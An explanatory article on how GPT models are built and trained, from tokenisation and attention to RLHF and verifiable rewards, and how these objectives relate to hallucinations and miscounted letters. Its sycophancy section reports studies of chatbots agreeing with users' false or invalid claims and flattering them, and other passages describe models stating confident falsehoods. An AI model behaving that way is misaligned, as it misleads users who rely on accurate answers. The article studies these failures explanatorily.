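# How GPT models are built and trained, and what their training objectives imply for chatbot errors

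## How a GPT turns text into a prediction

A generative pretrained transformer (GPT) is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each possible token comes next. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a GPT, developers adjust the network's parameters (the numbers it computes with) until it predicts the next token well across a very large corpus. In post-training, which includes all later stages, they turn the network into a chatbot. OpenAI introduced the first GPT in 2018 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek share the basic design.

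Chatbots built this way write fluent text, but some of it is false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and telling it to answer only if it knew. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January.

Such an answer is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, "confident, plausible falsehoods". Other researchers define the word by grounding instead of truth, and count any output without support in the training data or the prompt. When a model faithfully repeats a mistake from a web page, the output is false but grounded,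 so it is a hallucination only under the first definition. Researchers also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, such as the invented birthdays, which contradict the training data or the outside world.

A GPT model's errors may come partly from its training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, and partly from its architecture, which determines what the network can take in and how much it can compute before it answers. Errors also depend on the data, since large corpora contain plenty of mistakes for a model to reproduce, and on how people run the finished system, including its settings, the prompt and whether it can search the web. The phrase "it only predicts the next word" doesn't distinguish between these causes, which need different fixes. For example, cleaner data will do little for a network that never receives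 the letters of a word. Telling the causes apart requires some knowledge of what happens between the prompt and the next token.

### From text to vectors

Before the network processes a prompt such as "Paris is in", a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT models build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. Common words end up as one token each, and rare words are split into fragments. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. The tokeniser described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model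 Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone may download, has 201,088 tokens.

Suppose that each of the three words is one token. The tokeniser replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, and the later steps don't use the characters. The network uses the number to pick a row from the embedding table. That row is a vector, a list of learned numbers that represents the token. The vector had 512 entries in the 2017 transformer and has 2,880 in gpt-oss. The gpt-oss table holds 201,088 × 2,880 entries, or about 0.58 billion, and the network uses a second table of the same size at the end to get from a vector back to a token.

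Attention, the operation that comes next, does not account for the order of the tokens, so the network has to receive that information separately. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second vector of the same length, made of sines and cosines of the token's position at many frequencies. They also tried position vectors learned during training and got nearly identical results.

### Attention, worked by hand

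The three vectors now pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention is the only place where information moves from one token's position to another's. At every position the network multiplies the vector there by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to decide how much each position contributes, and it mixes the values accordingly. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

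$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ is a matrix whose rows are the queries, one per position. $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values in the same way. $K^{T}$ is the transpose of $K$, with rows and columns swapped, so $QK^{T}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The number $d$ is the length of a query or key. Softmax turns each row of scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ into positive weights that sum to one. The weight of score $s_i$ is $e^{s_i}$ divided by the sum of all the $e^{s_j}$.

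Here is the calculation for the last token, "in", with invented numbers. Suppose $d$ is 64, and the dot products of its query with the keys of "Paris", "is" and "in" are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three value vectors are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is roughly (2.75, 0.58). The position that held only the word "in" now holds mostly information from "Paris", which is needed to predict a country as the next token.

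Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, softmax would be applied to 16, 8 and 0, giving the first token a weight of 0.9997 and leaving almost nothing for the others. Longer vectors have larger dot products (if the entries are independent with variance 1, the variance of the dot product is $d$). Vaswani and colleagues suspected that unscaled scores would push softmax into regions where its output hardly responds to small changes in its input. Training works through small changes, so it would stall there.

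To generate text, the network uses a restriction called causal masking, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Before the softmax, the network sets every score that links a position to a later one to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. "Is", for example, can draw on "Paris" and on itself, but not on "in", which comes later. The vector at each position therefore depends only on the text up to that point, and the network can use it to predict what follows. Masking also lets developers train on every position of a document at once, because no position has access to the token it has to predict.

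A single attention operation produces a single average, which blurs the information it combines. Each layer therefore runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The layer then joins their outputs and projects them back to the original width. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer. Examples printed in the paper show heads with recognisably different functions, some related to the grammar of the sentence.

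The feed-forward step comes after attention and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it (from 512 entries to 2,048 in the 2017 model), replaces the negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that shrinks it back. The network adds the results of both the attention and feed-forward steps to the vectors they started from, so each position has a running sum, called the residual stream, that every layer adjusts. A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size to keep the sums from growing too large.

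### From scores to text

At the top of the stack, the network multiplies the final vector at the last position by the second large table, which produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The network's output is this list of probabilities for the next token, and it contains no entry for whether the resulting sentence would be true.

Something still has to pick a token. The usual way is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance equals its probability. Most systems let the operator adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, written $T$, which divides the scores before the softmax:

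$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "Paris is in", namely "France" with score 3, "the" with score 2 and "Italy" with score 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At 0.5 they are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. At 2 they flatten to 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and the system now places Paris in Italy about once in eight tries, with exactly the same parameters as before. That error belongs to the use of the model. As the temperature approaches zero the draw always picks the top token, which removes this kind of slip and no other. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, as one would expect of a random draw from a flat list of dates. A temperature of zero would have made it repeat one of them, and there is no reason to think it would have been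 the right one.

The system then appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text. If the draw gave "France", the next input is "Paris is in France", and so on until the draw produces a special token that marks the end. This is autoregressive generation. The network receives its own earlier output in the same form as the user's words, and it has no way to take a token back, only to write something further about it. (How far small errors build up over a long output is a question for experiments.)

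Kalai and colleagues argue that generating text one word at a time does not in itself force a model to make errors. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten exactly as a chain of distributions over the next word. Human speakers also produce one word at a time. The statistical point seems right, although the argument sets aside computation, which matters.

The network also has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, called the context window. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, including both the prompt and the answer. Text outside the window has no influence on the output. Widening the window takes much more computation because attention compares every position with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

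### From the 2017 transformer to gpt-oss

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for translation. It had a six-layer encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which wrote the translation token by token. Most earlier systems were recurrent. They processed a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward from each step to the next, so the computation for word 50 had to wait for the first 49. The transformer dropped recurrence, and with it the running summary, and handled all positions in parallel. It set a new record on the standard English-to-German test. The larger version trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, using a small fraction of the computation that the best earlier models had needed.

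OpenAI built GPT from the transformer's decoder, without the encoder. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan et al., 2018) presented the model now known as GPT-1, which was pretrained on unlabelled text and then trained further, separately for each task. It had 12 layers, according to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and 117 million parameters, according to the *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021). GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and, according to *mGPT* (2022), 48 layers of width 1,600. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reported that GPT-2, trained only to continue web pages, had begun to answer questions and translate without any training for those tasks.

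GPT-3 was a much larger version of GPT-2. The only change to the design was that in some layers each position attended to a band of nearby tokens instead of the whole text, which saves computation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and 96 heads in each layer. With width $w$, each layer has about $4w^2$ parameters in its attention matrices and $8w^2$ in its feed-forward matrices. Across 96 layers, this comes to 174 billion parameters, nearly all of the 175 billion that OpenAI reported. Two thirds of these are in the feed-forward matrices.

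The text in the window can also improve GPT-3's accuracy. When Brown and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt, without changing any parameters, accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3 to 71.2 per cent. Because the model is the same in both conditions, if it answers a question wrongly without the examples but correctly with them, missing knowledge alone cannot explain the error.

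The gpt-oss models of August 2025 show what happened to the design afterwards. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers, far fewer layers than GPT-3. Its changes are mostly about cost:

- Rotary position embeddings replace the added position vectors. The network rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the text. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their angles, so the attention score reflects how far apart two tokens are, wherever in the text they stand. With a further adjustment for long texts, the context window reaches 131,072 tokens.
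- Grouped-query attention saves memory. During generation a system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. Each layer of gpt-oss has 64 query heads, but they share 8 sets of keys and values, so the system stores 1,024 numbers per token and layer where it would otherwise store 8,192.
- In place of one feed-forward network per layer there are 128, called experts. A small learned matrix, the router, scores them for each token, and only the top four run. This is the mixture of experts. It leaves 5.1 billion parameters active for any one token, under 5 per cent of the total.

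OpenAI also made a smaller change, adding a learned extra term to the denominator of the softmax. Plain softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to some token even when none is relevant. The extra term lets the weights sum to less than one. If that term were 1 in the worked example above, the weights on "Paris", "is" and "in" would fall to 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08, and the remaining 0.08 or so would go to no token.

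Despite these changes, a gpt-oss model still ends with one score per token and a softmax, as GPT-1 did. It is harder to say how far this holds for the most capable chatbots, because their developers do not publish the architectures of closed frontier models, including layer counts, widths and numbers of experts. OpenAI does say that the gpt-oss tokeniser extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini, and that post-training used techniques similar to those for its closed model o3. These similarities are grounds for treating gpt-oss as related to the closed models, but they are not evidence that the closed models have the same architecture.

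### Letters inside tokens

Some errors follow from this process whatever the training objective. The best-known example is miscounting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they queried in May 2025, did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7. The network receives the word as something like four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. Each token is represented by a number in a vocabulary and then by a vector. The number for EEP doesn't indicate that the token has three letters or that none of them is a D. Any information the network has about how its tokens are spelled must come from text in which people spelled words out.

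But tokens cannot fully explain the error. DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning" model that writes intermediate text before its final answer, counts the letters reliably. It spelled the word out one letter at a time, checked each against D, and arrived at 1. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3 (a base model is the network as it stands after pretraining), with the same tokeniser and layers. If tokenisation had destroyed the information about letters, R1 could not have spelled the word. The information was somewhere in the parameters, but V3 did not use it when it answered immediately. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the error to a model that fits the task poorly. They give less weight to another possible cause, the rarity of such questions in the training data, because reasoning models can count the letters.

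The architecture made the problem awkward, but models could solve it with further training and room to spell out the word. Once the word is spelled out, each letter is a separate token in the context window, so attention can operate on the letters directly.

### Fixed depth and written steps

The same trick works for a more general reason. In gpt-oss-120b, every token passes through 36 layers, whether the next token is the last word of a proverb or the answer to a long sum. The mixture of experts changes which parameters run, but not the number of consecutive steps. When each step of a calculation depends on the previous result, the model can therefore do only a fixed number of steps per token, however long the problem is.

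Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, examined how this limits what a transformer can compute. Earlier results had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ does not contain every task that a finite automaton can do. A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of states that updates its state with each symbol it reads. It can, for example, track where each of five cups ends up after a long list of shuffles. Under the same conjectures, TC⁰ also excludes the problem of deciding whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way streets. A big enough transformer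 can still solve these problems for inputs of limited length, because the theorem concerns inputs that keep growing while the transformer stays the same size.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, and it loosens the limit. Each token the model writes goes back in as input, so the text itself can carry the state of a calculation from one run of the network to the next. This restores, through the output, some of the recurrence that the transformer gave up in 2017. How much power it adds depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of $n$ tokens:

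| Written steps | What a transformer can compute | What remains out of reach, if standard conjectures hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Simulating every finite automaton |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory | Finding routes through one-way networks |
| About n | Every finite automaton, and nothing that needs more than about n units of memory | The hardest problems that take polynomial time |
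| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Everything harder |

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any problem that such a short chain would help solve. A chain about as long as the prompt is enough to track the cups.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer, with a tape for its memory), writing one token per machine step. The hard part is reading the tape. The network must find the most recent token that wrote to a given cell, which requires comparing tape positions computed at different points in the text. Attention produces averages, and an average over 40 tokens has a different denominator from one over 90, so equal positions come out as unequal numbers. They solve this by putting the number $x$ and its scale $y$ into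 a short vector $(x, y, -x, -y)$ and normalising it. The common denominator cancels, and two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 when the underlying numbers match and less than 1 otherwise, which lets attention look up the cell.

These results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. The positive results also assume an idealised attention that gives equal weight to the selected tokens and zero to the rest, a slightly unusual mask, a slightly generalised normalisation, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. The limits hold with or without the special mask and normalisation. The context window also restricts real chains of thought. The construction for the one-way streets takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, on the order of a million for 1,000 tokens, and gpt-oss has room for only 131,072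 tokens. The general picture has still held up. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while those with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites separate work by Li and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion for networks of fixed numerical precision.

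OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-120b suggest that this matters outside a proof. Users can set the model to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and higher settings make it write longer chains of thought. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy without tools rose from 50.4 per cent at the low setting to 80.0 at medium and 92.5 at high. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the same settings gave 85.9, 88.0 and 90.0. Moving from low to high removed more than four fifths of the errors in mathematics but under a third of those on MMLU, though the comparison is not entirely fair because MMLU had less room to rise. OpenAI had trained the model to use its chains well, so the gain reflects training as much as extra computation. But the parameters were the same at every setting, and many of the mistakes at the low setting came from answering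 too early.

The invented birthday is a different kind of error. Writing out steps can extend a calculation or bring out something the parameters already hold, but it cannot recover a birthday they do not hold. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek's R1 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, without web search, it gave a wrong title and a wrong year, although it counts letters reliably. A GPT can give "I don't know" a high probability, because the phrase consists of ordinary tokens and nothing in the layers or the output table prevents it. Whether it does depends on its parameters, which come from training.

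## What each stage of training rewards

A network starts with random parameters, and its first predictions are useless. Pretraining improves them by comparison with real text. At each position in a document the network computes its probabilities for the next token, and the training program reads off just one of them, the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this number. A token to which the network gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at 0.01 costs 4.61. The unit is the nat, which only means that the logarithm is the natural one. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, write the total for a corpus as

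$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\sum_{i}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

where $x$ is a document from the corpus $\mathcal{D}$, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before that token, and $\theta$ for the parameters. Averaged over tokens, this is the cross-entropy loss. After each batch of text the program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Radford and colleagues stated the objective for GPT-1 the other way up, as a likelihood to maximise. The two versions agree, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

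In training, the network predicts each token from the real text before it, even where its own last prediction was wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. A chatbot, by contrast, has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, by Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), lists teacher forcing among the weaknesses of next-token prediction. They argue, following Bachmann and Nagarajan, that a model can use the part of an answer already revealed to guess the rest without learning to plan it. Their list is rather broad, though, as it also includes miscounted letters and the computing demands of attention, which have more to do with the tokeniser and the architecture than with the loss.

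### From loss to frequencies

Suppose that a certain prefix occurs many times in the corpus, and that the next token is A in 70 per cent of cases, B in 20 and C in 10. Write $p_i$ for these frequencies and $q_i$ for the network's probabilities. The average loss after this prefix is

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i \;=\; -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the network. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ lies from $p$. It is never negative, because $\ln x\le x-1$ for every positive $x$. Its negative, the sum of $p_i\ln(q_i/p_i)$, is therefore at most the sum of $q_i-p_i$, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Equality requires $q_i=p_i$ for every token, so the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in the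 data.

The table below shows the penalty for some other choices. The right-hand column gives the result under a different rule, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Probabilities for A, B, C (per cent) | Average loss in nats | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 33, 33, 33 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 98, 1, 1 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 100, 0, 0 | Infinite | 0.70 |

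A network that puts 98 per cent on the favourite has a higher average loss than one that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly, because B and C still turn up in 30 per cent of cases, and each time the loss is 4.61 nats. If a network gives B and C zero probability, its loss is infinite the first time either appears.

Most prefixes of more than a few words occur once in a corpus or not at all, so the network has to estimate the frequencies from similar prefixes. Its accuracy depends on its size, its architecture and the length of training. The frequencies also describe what people write, which may be false. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers would like a model to have information about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.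 A model that matched a corpus written by the whole population would assert it in roughly half of them.

### Calibration

In the reward column, the prefix is a question. The network receives many questions that it cannot tell apart, and the right answer is A for 70 per cent of them, B for 20 and C for 10. Always answering A gives an average reward of 0.70, while sampling answers in proportion to their frequencies gives $0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.54$. If the network gives the three answers with probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$, the average reward is $0.7q_A+0.2q_B+0.1q_C$. Moving any probability from B or C to A raises this average, so the best policy is to always answer A.

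A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent should be correct. The network that assigns 70, 20 and 10 per cent is calibrated. The network that gives A a probability of 100 per cent is not, because A is wrong three times in ten, yet this network receives more reward.

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. With ordinary sampling, the calibrated network gives a wrong answer 46 per cent of the time, and when it answers "B", the user doesn't see that it gave B a probability of only 20 per cent. Kalai and colleagues have derived lower bounds on the rate of such falsehoods. Developers can get the higher score without losing calibration by setting the temperature near zero. The system then answers A every time and scores 0.70, while the network's probabilities remain 70, 20 and 10 per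 cent. Training on a 0-or-1 reward changes the probabilities themselves.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when a model's probabilities collapse onto one answer, developers can no longer use them to judge its uncertainty. They might want to do so before relying on the model in a high-stakes setting.

Researchers often describe the contrast in terms of modes, the separate peaks of a distribution. The cross-entropy loss is mode-covering because it averages over the data, so it heavily penalises a model for leaving out anything the data contain. Other objectives use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions and averages over the model's own output. This divergence is mode-seeking. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that it penalises a model for generating text that is unlikely under the target, but not for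 omitting text that the target allows. In the example, going from 70/20/10 to 100/0/0 makes the forward divergence infinite but adds only 0.36 nats to the reverse one.

These labels can mislead because both divergences are zero when the model matches the target exactly, so the direction matters only to the extent that the model fails to match it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the shape of the target usually matters more, and that in reinforcement learning the target is often already a single narrow peak.

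### What "generative" and "pretrained" meant

The name GPT comes from a two-stage training method. A discriminative model estimates the probability of a label given a text, for example whether a film review is positive. A generative model estimates the probability of the text itself, so it can also produce text. In 2018 labelled examples were scarce but plain text was plentiful, so Radford and colleagues first pre-trained the network generatively on more than 7,000 unpublished books to find good starting parameters. They then fine-tuned it discriminatively on each task. At the end of pre-training, the network's perplexity was 18.4. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so 18.4 corresponds to a loss of 2.9 nats per token, or about as much uncertainty as an even choice between 18 tokens.

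Without pretraining, the same network's average score across the tasks dropped from 74.7 to 59.9. Radford and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to do many of the tasks during pretraining because doing them improves prediction. They tested this on the network before fine-tuning. To classify a review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next token. For multiple-choice questions, they chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. The network's scores on these tests rose steadily during pretraining.

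The size of the loss makes it plausible that predicting text teaches a network facts and procedures. After "The capital of France is", a network that has learned only to expect a city, and spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 of them, has a loss of 6.9 nats. A network that gives "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent has a loss of 0.05 nats. If the context doesn't contain the answer, the network can reach that lower loss only by storing the fact. Memory also works for "47 + 38 =", but there are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and a network that has some procedure for addition can predict sums that the corpus never states.

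But how much learning a fact lowers the loss depends on how often the fact comes up. Liu and colleagues imagine a corpus that states "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A network that ignores the brand and always predicts red with probability 1,000/1,001 has a loss of almost zero on each A sentence and 6.9 nats on each B sentence. The average is less than 0.01 nats per sentence about shoes, so learning about brand B can lower it very little. Liu and colleagues blame this on the pretraining paradigm itself. That seems too strong, because a network at the exact minimum of the loss would predict blue for brand B. But learning a rare fact lowers the loss so little that a network of limited size, trained for a limited time, may never learn it.

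Their measurements fit this account. The base version of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, correctly answered 13 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects. For 32 per cent of the questions, a search over the model's outputs found a correct answer among the high-probability candidates. The difference, about 19 per cent, is the share of questions for which the model held some information about the correct answer but ranked a wrong one above it.

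### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model continues documents. Given a question it may write an answer, or it may write four more questions, since exam papers do that too. Developers therefore begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes the data. The new data are example dialogues that show the wanted behaviour, so the text that best predicts them is the text of a helpful assistant. (Some researchers describe the result as a character, the Assistant persona.)

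InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the classic published case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote most of the prompts themselves, and the rest were requests that customers had submitted to earlier versions of the model. OpenAI trained the model on the full set 16 times. The loss on held-out examples began to get worse after the first pass, but further passes still improved people's ratings of the answers. Even at this stage, then, the loss that training minimised was only a rough guide to what the developers wanted.

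As in the earlier example, if demonstrators answer a kind of question in three different ways, a model that minimizes the loss reproduces all three at their frequencies. A less obvious problem arises when a contractor looks up an obscure birthday and writes the correct date. A model with no information about that birthday can't learn from this example how to derive the date, but it can easily learn to answer questions about birthdays with a date, in a confident tone. A demonstration of "I don't know" would teach abstention through the same loss, but the contractor would first have to find out which birthdays the model has stored.

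### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

It is easier to judge an answer than to write a perfect one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of that. The contractors for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. From these they trained a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Its loss is cross-entropy again, with the contractors' choices in place of the next token. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

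$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. A gap of 1 between two rewards means that 73 per cent of choices go to the better answer.

In the last step, the model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

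$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to keep the model from over-optimising the reward model. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so a model that drifts too far gets unreliable scores. The main version of InstructGPT also kept next-token prediction in the final stage, by adding the log-likelihood of ordinary pretraining text to the objective, because RLHF alone had lowered scores on some standard tests.

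This objective has an exact optimum. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the whole expression into a constant minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. A divergence is smallest at zero, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. It is the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Korbak and colleagues compare it to Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

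If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ produces them 73 and 27 per cent of the time, matching the rate at which people prefer one to the other. At $\beta=0.5$ the split is 88 to 12, and at $\beta=0.1$ the lower-reward answer almost disappears. A majority preference among contractors can therefore become nearly uniform behaviour in the model. With no penalty, the optimal policy produces only the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

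Rafailov and colleagues also used the formula to simplify the method. Solving it for $r$ expresses the reward through the ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can then train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This approach, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the same theoretical optimum as the original method, so any bias in the comparisons matters just as much.

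The comparisons measure how much particular people, following particular instructions, approve of an answer. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another in 72.6 per cent of cases. In training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when it conflicted with other aims. They asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only for the final evaluation. The formula for $\pi^*$ has no term for truth, so a false answer gains probability if people approve of it.

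### Sycophancy

The error one would most expect from this is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for a correction, a qualification or some resistance.

The formula shows how RLHF could produce sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that whether RLHF increases or decreases agreement with the user depends on the covariance, under the model before RLHF, between agreeing and earning reward. To a first approximation, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the rest. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim half the time before RLHF, and people prefer the endorsement in 55 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds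 to a reward gap of 0.2. The optimal model then endorses the claim 60 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 88 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They also found that five assistants of the time were sycophantic on four kinds of writing task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and took account of whether the user was right. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, people favored the more agreeable answer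 by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

How strongly RLHF encourages flattery depends on who makes the comparisons, on what subjects and under what instructions, not just on whether people like flattery. Even a small margin in favor of flattery could have a large effect at a low $\beta$, and a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user was right might learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

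Developers can also replace the human raters with a language model that grades answers by a written rubric, which can create similar pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps against rubrics built around values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with matched rubrics that played down those values. They had picked the values because they seemed likely to increase such agreement. Among randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it.

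### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on such tasks, and according to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) it has become the dominant way to train reasoning models. The objective has the same form as in RLHF, except that the reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. In a common version, called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, those two become more probable and the other six less so. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

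The check covers only the final answer, so a chain of thought affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. The model gets full reward for a faulty derivation that reaches the right number and none for a nearly perfect one with a slip at the end that makes the answer wrong.

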